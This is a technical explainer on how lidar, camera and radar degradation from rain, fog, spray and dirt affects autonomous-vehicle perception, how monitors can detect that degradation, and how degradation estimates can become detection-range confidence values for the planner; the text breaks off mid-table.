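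In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) tested in simulation how runs of missed detections affect collisions. They connected the driving software Apollo to a simulator, where its car followed another vehicle towards a red light. The vehicle ahead drove at 7, 10 or 15 m/s, and they removed it from Apollo's list of detected objects for random intervals. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75% and then levelled off. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more than the detection rate, and the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate if the gaps were short.

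Short gaps were sometimes harmful. In a test with a pedestrian crossing the road, the software repeatedly lost track of the pedestrian and treated each new detection as a new object. When the chance of this approached 50% per frame, the software could not estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake.

A gap in the data of less than half a second can cause a collision. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes highway tests in which the vehicle ahead disappeared from the data for more than 0.4 seconds, and collisions followed in 27.3% of runs. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as new and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. The example car travels 18 m in that time. The study is about deliberate attacks, but a splash of water could hide a vehicle for just as long.

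The camera and lidar can also miss the same obstacle at the same time. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that their errors should be approximately independent even in bad weather, because the camera might miss an object while the lidar might detect a ghost. If each sensor misses an obstacle once in 1,000 times and the misses are independent, both miss it once in a million. If a tenth of each sensor's misses have a cause that makes both miss, they fail together about once in 10,000 times. The dense fog in the Ingolstadt hall and the motorway spray in Audi's recordings degraded both sensors at once, so the independence argument is weakest when the vehicle most needs a second sensor.

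Bad weather also makes failing to detect an object more dangerous. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle et al., 2022) estimates a vehicle's collision rate by multiplying its rate of perception errors by the probability of a situation where an error would cause a collision, and treats the two as independent. Rain can increase both, because it hides objects and lengthens the stopping distance.

### A confident wrong distance

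Degradation can also make a measured distance wrong while its reported error stays small. Suppose spray behind a vehicle makes the lidar measure the vehicle as 1 m closer than it is. The lidar still reports a standard error of 0.1 m, while the radar's standard error is 0.5 m.

A common way to combine the two is to weight each measurement by one over its squared error. The lidar then has a weight of 100 and the radar a weight of 4, so the lidar counts for 96% of the result. If the radar happens to be exactly right:

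actual error = 100/104 × 1 m ≈ 0.96 m

stated error = 1/√(100 + 4) ≈ 0.1 m

The radar alone would have had a typical error of 0.5 m, and the software's figure for that error would have been correct. If the software also had the correct figure for the lidar's typical error, now 1 m, it would give the lidar a weight of 1 and the radar a weight of 4. The combined estimate would then have a typical error of 0.45 m, slightly better than the radar alone. So here, too, the degraded data help if the software has an accurate figure for their error.

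Comparing the lidar and radar measurements may not reveal the problem. Given the sensors' claimed errors, the difference between their measurements should have a standard deviation of 0.51 m. A difference of 1 m is just under two standard deviations, so software that rejects only differences above three standard deviations would accept it. If the spray stays in place, averaging ten scans would lower the lidar's stated error to about 0.03 m without reducing the actual error.

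### Degraded and missing lidar in fusion models

Many detection models learn how to combine camera and lidar data instead of using fixed formulas. *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) points out that a degraded sensor still produces internal features of the expected shape, so corrupted information can pass through the model.

In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) tested fairly directly whether degraded data can be worse than none. They limited the lidar's view to 120 degrees and left the cameras intact. The mAP of BEVFusion, a widely used camera–lidar model, fell from 66.9 to 20.2. A camera-only model scored 32.6, so the limited lidar data were worse than none for BEVFusion. Their own model, Grace-BEV, adjusts how it combines the sensors and scored 41.1 with the same limited lidar view, so the remaining lidar data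 were still useful.

Other results from the same paper show that a degraded signal is not always worse than a missing one. When the lidar data disappeared completely, BEVFusion scored 0.0, because it had no way to fall back on the cameras. When the lidar kept four of its 32 beams, BEVFusion scored 41.2, well above the camera-only model.

*SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) also compares degraded lidar data with missing lidar data. It uses *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark whose most severe beam reduction leaves four lidar beams and does not change the camera images. The table shows the results as nuScenes detection scores, scaled here to 0–100. This score combines mAP with errors in properties such as position and speed.

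| Model | Both sensors healthy | Four lidar beams left | No lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 70.3 | 30.5 | 10.7 |
| SB-BEVFusion, averaging version | 69.7 | 31.9 | 24.4 |
| UniBEV | 68.5 | 39.8 | 42.4 |

Only UniBEV did better with no lidar than with badly degraded lidar. It also had by far the best camera-only performance, which supports the view that missing input is safer than degraded input only when the fallback works.

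These tests, like those by Kumar and colleagues, remove lidar points artificially. The results also depend on the benchmark. With four lidar beams left, BEVFusion's detection score was 52.4 in the tests by Zhang and colleagues but 30.5 in these.

Thai and colleagues offer more evidence that degraded data remain useful. They added small correction modules to a detection model without changing the rest of it. The model's average precision for cars rose from 34.6 to 54.7 in simulated snow and from 42.0 to 62.2 in simulated rain, compared with about 86 in clear conditions. The modules had no access to clean or earlier data, so the extra detections must have come from information in the degraded data that the original model had not used.

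A driving model's explanations may not reveal degraded input either. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tested a model that explains its decisions in words. The model's average path error rose only from 2.00 to 2.30 m overall, but under heavy image noise 70.6% of its paths deviated by more than 5 m. Its explanations gave no sign of the degradation.

### An experiment in tunnel smoke

*When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with both degraded and missing lidar data. The researchers drove a ground robot along a P-shaped route and through a round tunnel, each once in clear air and once in dense artificial smoke. The robot had a 16-beam lidar, radars and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. It made two estimates of its position, one from lidar and inertial data and one from radar and inertial data, and a degradation detector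 decided which to use.

The detector summarises each lidar scan in 12 numbers. Six measure the number of points and how densely they fill the space. The other six are the age of the scan, the gap between the lidar-based and radar-based positions, the movement of the point cloud's centre, the robot's rotation rate, and the median and spread of the intensity.

A neural network learned to reproduce sequences of 100 scans from the clear-air run on the P-shaped route. It reproduces unfamiliar patterns less accurately, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the lidar is degraded. The detector averages this error over the latest 50 scans and switches to radar if the average exceeds the 99th percentile of the errors in healthy data.

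The network runs only when a new scan arrives, so it cannot detect that scans have stopped. A separate check also switches to radar if the latest scan is more than 1.5 seconds old. The next section covers other ways to monitor a sensor.

| Smoke run | Switch to radar | Lidar data out of date | Lidar-based position |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-shaped route | 78 s | 130 s | diverged by about 18 km |
| Round tunnel | about 35 s | about 90 s | stopped updating |

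On the P-shaped route, the lidar kept delivering data for 52 seconds after the detector had switched to radar. An age check alone would have accepted those data. Mukherjee and colleagues write that in the round tunnel, the age check triggered the switch once the lidar stopped updating. But by their reported times, the switch happened about 55 seconds before the data were out of date, which would mean that the neural network triggered it. An age check would still detect that data have stopped, but this run does not clearly show it doing so before the neural network.

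The 18 km figure is the root-mean-square difference between the lidar-based position and the system's output, which followed the radar after the switch. The researchers had no independent record of where the robot was, so the figure measures disagreement between two estimates. The lidar-based estimate must still have been badly wrong, because the switching time and the share of the run spent on lidar imply that the run lasted less than five minutes, and a ground robot could not have travelled 18 km in that time.

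Some of that gap may have built up after 130 seconds, when there were no fresh scans to correct the inertial estimate, so the figure does not measure the harm from the degraded scans alone. The output differed from the radar-based position by only 1.1 m, but this is little evidence of its accuracy, because after the switch the output was the radar-based position.

In the two clear-air runs, the detector caused no lasting switch to radar. However, its training data came from one of those runs, so only the other is an independent test for false alarms.

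The point counts and densities were the most useful inputs for early detection. Without them, the switch on the P-shaped route came at 125 seconds, only 5 seconds before the data were out of date. Small differences between versions of the detector are less informative, because removing the age check moved the switch from 78.0 to 76.7 seconds, and removing one of two triggers should not make a switch happen earlier.

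### How satellite navigation separates the two failures

Aviation has long treated a lost navigation signal and a misleading one as different problems. When an aircraft loses the corrections that make satellite positions precise enough for some landing approaches, the pilot may have to accept a less precise type of approach or abort, according to Garmin's *Loss of SBAS*. This is inconvenient, but pilots have a procedure for it, whereas a wrong position that appears valid gives them no reason to start a procedure.

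Engineers use the term integrity for protection against misleading information. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011) defines it as the trust that can be placed in the information's correctness, including the system's ability to warn users in time. It concerns rare, large errors rather than the typical errors that accuracy describes.

*Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines the alert limit as the largest position error that an operation can tolerate, and the time to alert as the longest permitted delay between the error passing that limit and an effective warning. Under its definitions, a hazardous event occurs when the system declares its position usable, the actual error is above the alert limit and no effective warning arrives in time. Integrity requires the probability of this event to stay below a set value.

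The system cannot observe its actual error, so it calculates a protection level, a bound that the error should almost never exceed. If the protection level is above the alert limit, the system should stop providing the position for that operation.

The same method applies to the lidar and radar example. Suppose the car can tolerate a distance error of 0.75 m and sets its protection level at five times the stated error.

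| Case | Error | Protection level | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy lidar and radar | typically 0.1 m | 0.5 m | usable |
| Degraded lidar, undetected, and radar | 0.96 m | 0.5 m | misleading, but the car uses it |
| Degraded lidar, detected, and radar | typically 0.45 m | 2.2 m | not usable for this task |
| Radar alone | typically 0.5 m | 2.5 m | not usable for this task |

In the table, only undetected degradation produces a hazardous event. In the last two rows, the car loses a service but can respond, for example by leaving a larger gap to the vehicle ahead.

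A car has much less time to raise an alert than the 10 seconds over which the tunnel detector averages its data (50 scans at about five per second). The example car travels 15 m in half a second, so it would cover 300 m in that time. A severe change could cross the threshold sooner, but the experiment does not show how soon, because the researchers timed the switch relative to the end of the data rather than the first effect of the smoke.

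A protection level is only as reliable as the list of problems it is based on. The National Academies call the need for threat models the most important lesson from WAAS, the US system that corrects GPS positions for aircraft. These models describe events that could harm the user, and they were what the work on WAAS originally lacked most. A lidar error bound that leaves out dirt on the sensor cover has the same weakness, even if engineers calculate the rest carefully.

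Yan and colleagues also separate integrity from credibility, which is whether the evidence supports the stated error. A credible report can show that the error is too large for the task. If the system ignores a cause that affects two sensors at once, for instance, the stated error can be too small without causing immediate harm. A degradation monitor therefore has to state the error correctly, and the vehicle has to decide whether that error is acceptable.

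*Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2019 paper, applies alert limits and protection levels to a road vehicle's position. Both are harder to apply to object detection, because a missed pedestrian has no distance error to compare with a limit. The nearest equivalent would be a limit on the miss rate for a given type of object at a given distance.

Using the terms does not by itself make a system safe. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026), a proposal for locating vehicles in road tunnels, defines nominal, degraded and fallback states. It cautions that claims about integrity need evidence of how often the error stays within its bound, how often the system wrongly reports that it is safe, and how quickly the system warns of a problem. The factor of five in the example above is not supported by such evidence.

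### When sudden loss is worse

A sudden loss of lidar at 30 m/s can be more dangerous than mild undetected degradation. A film that passes 90% of the light each way still leaves the example car with a lidar range of 135 m. If the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², it stops within 105 m, so that range is enough. Losing the lidar forces the car to act at once, without its best measurement of distance.

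The car's last good scan gives it some protection. If that scan showed a clear road for 150 m, the car can stop within the distance it has already checked. However, another vehicle could move into its path during the six seconds it takes to stop.

Undetected degradation before the failure can remove that protection. Behind the film that passes 70% of the light, the example car's lidar had a range of only 88 m in rain, while the car's software still assumed 150 m. If the lidar then fails completely, the car will stop 17 m beyond the road it has checked. Detecting degradation early therefore also makes a later total failure less dangerous.

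The driving software can respond to a total loss of signal within seconds, but dirt on the sensor cover may go unnoticed for a whole journey. Possenti and colleagues also distinguish sudden lidar hardware failures from slow degradation, such as when an ageing laser or receiver shortens the range and adds noise. Because these changes are gradual, each scan may look the same as the one before.

### The cost of discarding usable data

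A vehicle could avoid silent degradation by rejecting lidar data at the first sign of a problem, but it would lose useful information. In the obstacle example, ignoring the degraded lidar raises the risk after an empty scan from 1 in 166 to 1 in 100. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, switching from BEVFusion to the camera-only model when four lidar beams were left would have lowered the mAP from 41.2 to 32.6.

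Aviation has the same trade-off. Yan and colleagues note that cautious assumptions about satellite errors can inflate protection levels and make the service available less often. *Real-Time Ionospheric Threat Adaptation to Increase CAT-I GBAS Availability in Equatorial Regions* describes one way to recover some of that availability for aircraft landing systems.

Some evidence suggests that false alarms on motorways are less dangerous than missed obstacles, which can lead directly to a collision. Oboril and colleagues analysed recorded traffic on German motorways and found that a false alarm had noticeable consequences only if it caused emergency braking for more than one second. A one-second false alarm could cause a severe collision only if the following vehicle was less than 20 m behind at 130 km/h.

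That result favours caution, but it covers only short false alarms in lane-following traffic. A monitor that wrongly reports a dirty window could do so for much longer than a second. If the car responds by stopping in a motorway lane, it creates a new hazard.

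## How to detect degradation while driving

A degradation monitor has to infer degradation from indirect signals, because the car has no second, perfectly clean lidar for comparison. Each signal responds to only some kinds of degradation and also changes for harmless reasons, such as sunlight or an empty road. The signals that are easiest to obtain come from inside the sensor. Monitors that use learned models take the most effort, because they need many hours of recordings.

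### Signals inside the sensor

A lidar can measure light reflected by its own cover separately from light returning from the scene, because the cover's reflection reaches the receiver almost immediately. Foam, dew and thick mud can increase this reflection. A manufacturer can turn a measurement of it, such as Ouster's window value, into a blockage flag by choosing a threshold. A cleaning cloth or a car-wash brush can trigger the same flag.

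A smooth film of water can weaken the reflection from a lidar cover. An uncoated polycarbonate surface reflects about 5% of the light that meets it head-on. With water on top, the water and plastic surfaces together reflect about 3%, because water's refractive index lies between those of air and plastic. A flag that triggers only on stronger reflections would miss this film. Anyone relying on a manufacturer's flag needs to know how much range the lidar has lost by the time the flag appears.

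Echo width is how long the returning pulse stays above the noise level, converted into metres. A stronger return stays above the noise for longer, so the width is a rough measure of strength. Fog can change it in either direction. Vargas Rivero and colleagues cite climate-chamber tests in which echoes became wider as the fog thickened, but in their own outdoor tests, echoes from asphalt were narrower in fog than in clear air. They suspect that the angle explains the difference, because fog adds to the echo from a surface that faces the beam but not to the echo from a road, which the beam hits at a slant. A rule tuned in a chamber to treat wider echoes as a sign of fog could therefore classify fog as clear air on the road.

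Sunlight raises the lidar's noise level, which shortens its range even when the cover is clean. A monitor can account for this if the lidar reports ambient near-infrared light. However, the noise level is a poor guide to dirt, because a film that blocks 30% of the laser light also blocks about 30% of the sunlight, a drop that a passing cloud could also cause.

### Nine months above a car park

Sunlight alone can change the number of lidar returns as much as rain does. Vargas Rivero and colleagues recorded 639 hours of data with a roof-mounted lidar above a car park from April to December 2017, including 74 hours of rain, 45 of fog and 9 of snow. A weather station 7 km away provided the labels for rain, snow and sunlight. It did not report fog, so the researchers started and stopped the fog recordings by hand.

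In clear weather, the lidar recorded an average of 257 first echoes per scan at night and 190 by day. Second echoes from the same pulse fell from 66 at night to 20 by day. The researchers attribute the difference to the higher noise level in sunlight, which hides weak returns.

The effect was larger within 5 m of the sensor, where most returns come from the cover or from particles in the air. The table shows the average number of detections per scan in that region.

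| Weather | Night | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 244 | 86 |
| Fog | 313 | 114 |
| Snow | 344 | 137 |
| Rain | 661 | 238 |

A rainy day and a clear night give almost the same number of detections, so a monitor with one fixed threshold for that number could not distinguish them. Fog produces fewer detections than rain, probably because its small droplets reflect too little light to exceed the sensor's detection threshold.

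The researchers then tested whether software could recognise the weather from a single scan. They described each scan with twelve numbers, such as the count, the spread of distances and the average echo width. Their classifier gives a new scan the label of the most similar scans in its training data. They tested it on the nearby air and, separately, on a strip of asphalt 33 to 37 m away. Five of the twelve numbers worked about as well as all of them and gave these F1 scores:

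| Weather | Air, night | Air, day | Asphalt, night | Asphalt, day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 85% | 93% | 91% | 97% |
| Fog | 85% | 89% | 91% | 97% |
| Rain | 99% | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| Snow | 99% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

Most of the classifier's errors at night were confusions between fog and clear air. It detected fog better from returns off the asphalt, a familiar surface, than from returns off the fog itself. With all twelve numbers, it labelled 5% of night-time fog scans as clear when it used the asphalt, compared with 16% when it used the nearby air.

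A moving car has no familiar strip of asphalt to use as a reference, so Vargas Rivero and colleagues suggest selecting an unobstructed patch of road and averaging over time. They expect the method for nearby air to transfer directly. The classifier's scores may also be too high, because the training and test data could contain nearly identical scans. The scans come from ten-second samples, and the researchers do not say that they kept all scans from a sample in the same set.

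A weather label can indicate that degradation is likely, but it does not show how much range the sensor has lost. Dreissig and colleagues note that heavier rain does not always produce a worse point cloud.

### Signals in the point cloud

Any lidar that delivers a point cloud allows the following checks without extra hardware.

| Signal | Catches | Misses | Imitated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of returns | heavy loss across much of the view | returns that are weaker but still above the threshold | open country, sunlight |
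| Average intensity | gradual loss before points disappear | fog or dust that adds bright points nearby | road signs, a change of surface |
| Points very close to the sensor | fog, rain and spray around the car | a clear film on the cover | insects, exhaust fumes |
| Road coverage | shorter range, a wet road | a drop on the cover above the horizon | dark asphalt, a hill crest, dense traffic |
| Return strength from known surfaces | a film on the cover, loss in the air | directions with no known surface | wet or dirty surfaces |

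Points close to the sensor are easy to interpret. The example car's lidar is 1.8 m up, so a point 0.5 m away cannot be on the road. In the Ingolstadt hall, Sezgin and colleagues found that the nearest point was usually on the ground in dry air but very close to the sensor in rain and fog.

*Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) combines the arrangement of the points with their intensity in a quality score that needs no training. The method divides the scan into a grid of directions and calculates the spatial autocorrelation in each cell, which measures whether neighbouring beams record similar distances:

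I = (N / W) × Σ wᵢⱼ(rᵢ − r̄)(rⱼ − r̄) / Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²

N is the number of points in the cell, r is a point's distance, r̄ is the average distance, wᵢⱼ is the weight given to each pair of points, and W is the sum of the weights. I is high for a car's surface and low for scattered raindrops. In heavy rain, some lidars record a dense clump of false returns that resembles an object. These points are usually very dim, so the method multiplies I by a factor that grows as the average intensity falls below normal. It ignores unusually high intensity because every nearby road sign raises the average.

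The researchers applied the score to more than 10,000 miles of data from trucks with 905 nm and 1,550 nm lidars. Two details of the formula are worth checking before implementing it. One suggested option gives every pair of points the same weight, but I then equals −1/(N − 1), which depends only on the number of points and not on the distances between them. With other weights, a dense clump can have a positive I, and multiplying that by a factor above 1 raises the quality score of a dim clump, when the aim is to lower it. Subtracting a penalty instead would avoid this problem. The intensity factor may also fail in fog like that in the Ingolstadt hall, which raised the average intensity.

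Road coverage can be used to estimate range, but a wet road reduces it just as a dirty cover does. If the example car's view of dry asphalt has shrunk from 60 m to 47 m, the cube law for road returns implies that a film on the cover passes about 70% of the light each way, which would reduce the range for the 150 m target to 105 m. If a smooth film of water on the road cuts the view of asphalt to 28 m, the same calculation implies that the cover passes only 32% and that the target range is 48 m, although the actual range for a dry vehicle could still be close to 150 m.

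Surfaces of known reflectivity at several distances can separate dirt on the cover from loss in the air. Dividing the measured power by the power expected in clear air with a clean cover gives T² × exp(−2αR), where T is the share of light the cover passes each way. Taking logarithms gives a straight line:

ln(measured / expected) = 2 ln T − 2αR

The height of the line at zero distance gives the loss at the cover, and its slope gives the loss in the air. With T = 0.7 and rain of α = 0.002 per metre, a surface 20 m away returns 45% of its expected power and one at 100 m returns 33%. Those two measurements are enough to calculate both T and α.

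On the road, this calculation would need the raw signal strength, because many lidars correct the intensity they report for distance. It would also need surfaces whose reflectivity has not changed, but rain changes the reflectivity of road signs and vehicles by wetting them. The surfaces with the weakest returns disappear from the data, so an average over the remaining ones underestimates the signal loss. A monitor therefore also has to count expected surfaces that return no signal.

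### Evidence from outside the lidar

Radar is the most useful comparison in fog and dust because it keeps working in both. If the radar tracks a car 80 m ahead and the lidar records nothing there, the lidar has probably lost range in that direction. The comparison only works when there is traffic or another object that both sensors should detect. Radar can also report false objects, for example when a guardrail reflects its signal, and these look like lidar misses.

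Radar can also detect the rain itself. Sezgin and colleagues' radar picked up drops as far as 5 m away in rain of 16 mm/h, and as far as 11 m away in the heaviest rain. Degradation can also be detected by comparing positions calculated from lidar and radar, as the tunnel-smoke detector does. Mukherjee and colleagues combine this comparison with other signals, because the shape of the surroundings or the robot's movement can be mistaken for degradation when only one signal is used.

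A camera offers more detail than radar, but fog and spray can degrade both the camera and the lidar, so their agreement in those conditions is weak evidence that either is working properly. If they disagree, that alone does not show which is wrong.

A map can help interpret the ambiguous zero in the lidar's range field. If the map shows a wall 60 m away in one direction and the lidar records nothing there, the beam probably did not go into open sky. A lorry parked in front of the wall would normally produce a nearer point. However, a demolished wall or an error in the car's position would cause a false alarm, and the car may have calculated its position from the same degraded lidar data.

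Comparing scans over several minutes works well for detecting drops and patches of dirt, which stay in place on the sensor cover while the scene moves past. A monitor can record how often each direction produces a return during that time. A roof rack or a long motorway wall can create a pattern similar to that of dirt. The check misses an even film, which affects all directions equally. It also misses dirt that builds up slowly if the baseline adapts at the same pace, so the monitor needs a stored baseline from a clean cover.

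Wiper and weather data cost almost nothing on a connected car. Vargas Rivero and colleagues list wipers, fog lights, temperature and reports from other vehicles among the possible sources. Wipers clean the windscreen but not a lidar on the roof, and drops can remain on the lidar's cover after the driver has switched the wipers off. A distant weather station may miss a local shower. These data are therefore most useful for deciding how much evidence of degradation the monitor should require. For example, a smaller fall in lidar intensity should be enough to suggest degradation when the wipers are running.

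### Classifiers for dirty covers and bad weather

A classifier can combine many weak signals, but it may learn features of the test site as well as those of the dirt. Vargas Rivero and colleagues describe an early version that used only returns within 1.6 m of the sensor. It distinguished a clean cover, salt, frost and two kinds of dirt with 78% accuracy. The sensor was stationary with nothing in front of it, and the contamination covered the whole window.

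Jati, Molan and colleagues (2024), in *AutoGrAN*, tested a newer classifier at more than one site. They put a transparent plastic cover around a 128-beam lidar on a car and sprayed the cover with water, salt water, dust, mud or oil. One spray counted as light contamination, three as medium and five as heavy. They recorded a target car 5 m away in a narrow underground passage, and 10 m and 20 m away in an outdoor car park.

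Their classifier groups nearby points into small cubes, links neighbouring cubes into a graph, and uses a neural network to label the whole scan as clean or contaminated. The table compares its F1 score with that of a random forest, a simpler method that uses overall statistics of the points' coordinates and intensities.

| Training data | Test data | Random forest | AutoGrAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car park, 10 m | Car park, 20 m | 0.97 | 0.92 |
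| Car park, 20 m | Car park, 10 m | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Car park, 10 m | Passage | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Car park, 20 m | Passage | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| Passage, 5 m | Car park, 10 m | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Passage, 5 m | Car park, 20 m | 0.34 | 0.95 |

The simple method did better in the car park where it was trained but failed at a new site, so testing only in the car park would have favoured the wrong monitor.

AutoGrAN mostly missed light contamination. When the researchers trained it in the car park and tested it in the passage, it also missed some cases of mud drops at every level from light to heavy. They explain that the drops cover only a small part of the sensor. That part may still face the vehicle ahead, which a single label for the whole scan cannot show.

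The clean plastic cover caused all the false alarms. Jati and colleagues consider this unimportant because a production lidar would not have the cover. But every contaminated scan had the cover and some of the clean scans did not, so the classifier may have partly learned to detect the plastic, which would make its scores too high.

Sezgin and colleagues labelled their training data by sensor performance instead of by weather. For lidar, they measured the spread of the points on a test car. For the camera, they used the detection model's confidence and how closely its box matched the car. For radar, they counted the points on the car. Their monitor rates each sensor as good, moderate or poor using fuzzy logic, a set of rules in which a value can belong partly to more than one category. They chose fuzzy logic because safety engineers can inspect the rules.

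The monitor rates lidar and radar separately for every 2 m of distance. In one foggy scan, it rated the lidar good at close range and worse farther away, which is much more useful to a driving system than a report that only says "fog". The monitor gives the camera one rating for the whole image. In fog with about 8 m of visibility, it rated a daytime image good, and the detection model did draw an accurate box around the test car. It would be dangerous for the vehicle to apply that rating to a pedestrian 40 m away.

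### Monitors that measure distance from normal

No training set can include every kind of dirt and weather, so an anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and measures how far new data differ from them. The tunnel-smoke detector, for example, learns only from undegraded scans.

*Lidar degradation quantification for autonomous driving in rain* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) used a related method to measure degradation from a moving car. According to the survey *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022), software turns each lidar scan into a flat image of intensities, and a neural network converts the image into a point in an abstract space. Training places the points for scans without rain inside a sphere and moves the points for rainy scans away from its centre. A scan's degradation score is its point's distance from the centre.

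The researchers tested this score on simulated drives and on real data. On the simulated drives, its rank correlation with rainfall reached 0.82, where 1 would mean that the score put all the scans in the correct order of rainfall. This correlation shows that the score usually rises with rain, but not how many metres of range a given score represents. The score also covers the whole scan, so it cannot locate a cloud of spray. In *SmartRainNet*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023) went on to calculate an uncertainty score for each laser measurement by modelling how that measurement depends on neighbouring ones.

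*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera monitor that attaches to an existing detection model. The monitor arranges images by the type and severity of their degradation in what the researchers call a degradation manifold. During training, they apply the same combination of effects, such as blur and noise, to two different photographs and teach the network to place the results close together and images with different degradation further apart. The network therefore learns to ignore what the photographs show.

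An image's score is its distance from the average position of clean images. The researchers set the alarm threshold by choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms on clean images. A different camera may need a new threshold.

One test measured how often a monitor scored a randomly chosen degraded image higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 50%. On artificially degraded photographs, one version of the monitor reached 89% for the mildest effects and 97% for the strongest. The best signal based on the detection model's own confidence rose only from 53% to 78%. The model gives confidence scores only for objects it detects, so a monitor that relies on them can have nothing to measure when an image is too poor for any detections.

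Results in real bad weather ranged from 64% to 97%, and adding artificial weather to the training data improved them. Becker and colleagues state that the score does not predict whether the model will miss an object. A nearby car can still be visible in a degraded image, and the model can fail on a clean one. They trained mainly on effects such as noise, blur and compression, so a patch of mud on the lens would need a separate test.

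### Why removing false returns can hide the problem

Some monitors label individual points as weather instead of scoring the whole scan. Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-based Detection of Adverse Weather Effects in LiDAR Data*, trained a neural network that calculates a score fₖ for how well each point fits each class of solid object. It combines the scores into one number, called the energy:

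E = −log Σ exp(fₖ)

The energy is low if the point fits at least one class well and high if it fits none. Training pushes the energy of solid points below −5 and that of weather points above 5, so a threshold between these values separates them.

On road recordings of tyre spray, the energy method found 99.3% of the spray points. About one in eight of the points it flagged belonged to a real surface. A conventional filter that looks for points with few neighbours found only 64% of the spray, because spray forms dense clusters, and about half of the points it flagged belonged to real surfaces. The energy method also recognised spray well after training only on snow, but it was less reliable after training on simulated fog.

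Labels like these show where the spray is, but deleting the labelled points does not recover what the spray hides. Suppose a vehicle is 110 m ahead of the example car, behind the 5 m of spray that reduces the lidar's range to 91 m. The lidar detects the spray but not the vehicle. If a perfect filter deletes the spray points, that direction is left empty, and the software may then mark the space as free. Without the filter, the spray points could have made the car slow down.

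Precision and recall do not reflect this danger, for the same reason that ground-detection scores do not reflect missing road points. The same limit applies to newer filters such as *TADNet* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which cleans point clouds recorded in rain, snow and fog. A safer design excludes the false returns from object detection but keeps them as evidence for the monitor and marks the space behind them as unknown.

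### Why a steady return count does not show that a target is detectable

In *AVD*, Chandra, Thareja and George (2026) tested a small lidar for a remotely operated wheelchair in water mist, in dust and behind a thin film. They placed objects such as a translucent bottle and crumpled foil up to about 1 m away and recorded 2,025 scans. For each scan, they calculated the share of forward-facing measurements that returned a valid distance. On average, this share was 96% of its value in clear conditions in mist, 93% in dust and 77% behind the film. The lidar did not completely lose its forward view in any scan.

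These figures do not show that the lidar detected the objects. A simple obstacle test, which required at least three points within 1.1 m, was positive in all 1,878 scans with an object, but also in all 147 scans without one, because walls and furniture were close enough to trigger it. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the lidar continued to record nearby returns.

The return count was highest with no object present. In those scans, 86% of the forward measurements were valid, compared with 55% when the crumpled foil was there, although the mix of conditions differed between the two groups. A monitor that treated a high count as a sign of good data would have rated the scans with nothing to detect as the best.

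The wheelchair's planned health monitor would check only whether each sensor delivers data at the expected rate. It would detect a fault like the loose wire that made the inertial sensor lose 59 of 100 samples in one run, but it would miss a film of dirt on a lidar that kept scanning at its normal rate.

On the example car, a monitor that measures how far returns exceed the detection threshold can detect a loss of range that doesn't change the count of nearby points. In clear air with a clean cover, a target that is just detectable at 150 m returns 56 times the threshold power at 20 m. Behind a film that passes 70% of the light each way, it returns 28 times the threshold at 20 m. By the square law, that return would fall to the threshold at 105 m, a loss of 45 m of range.

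## How to turn a degradation estimate into a confidence value

A degradation monitor may estimate that the lidar's cover passes 70% of the light, or that a camera image is far from normal. The planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, cannot act on either estimate directly because neither indicates whether the sensors would detect a stopped car in time.

### What the planner needs to know

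A useful report gives, for each direction, the distance at which the sensor can currently detect a given object and the probability that it will. The object matters because detection range depends on how much light the object reflects. With the film that cuts the example car's range from 150 m to 105 m, the sensor can detect a surface that reflects a quarter as much light at only half the reduced range.

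The probability matters because at 150 m the lidar detects the target on only half of its pulses. Detecting it on 98% of pulses takes 1.4 times the received power (a peak of seven standard deviations of the noise instead of five), which shortens the range in clear air by a factor of √1.4, or about 1.18.

| Condition | Range at 50% of pulses | Range at 98% of pulses |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air, clean cover | 150 m | 127 m |
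| Clear air, film passing 70% | 105 m | 89 m |
| Rain (α = 0.002 per metre), same film | 88 m | 76 m |

The car needs 105 m to stop from 30 m/s, including its reaction time. Behind the film in clear air, the 50% figure is just long enough for this stop, but the 98% figure is 16 m too short.

The planner needs the probability of detecting a whole object, not the probability that a single pulse returns. If the software recognises an object when at least three of five pulses return, and misses are independent, a 98% chance of return per pulse gives about a 99.99% chance of recognising the object per scan, while a 50% chance per pulse gives 50%. But misses may not be independent, because a patch of dirt can block all five pulses at once. It is therefore safer to measure the miss rate on whole objects than to calculate it from pulses.

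The estimate of the film is uncertain. If the monitor can only narrow the transmitted light to between 65% and 75%, the 98% range in clear air lies between 82 and 95 m. Reporting 82 m is the cautious choice, because an overestimate can lead to a collision.

A learned degradation score has no physical unit, so engineers have to link it to a detection range by experiment. They can record known targets at several distances in many conditions, group the recordings by score and count the detections. Suppose the lidar detects a dark car in 196 of 200 recordings at 60 m, but in only 150 of 200 at 80 m, when the score is between 0.3 and 0.4. For scores in that interval, the monitor can then report a range of 60 m with a measured miss rate of 2%. This result holds only for the sensor, target and kinds of degradation in the recordings.

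### Four ways to report degradation

| Format | Example | What the planner can do | What the planner still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | "degraded" | switch to a fallback | severity and direction |
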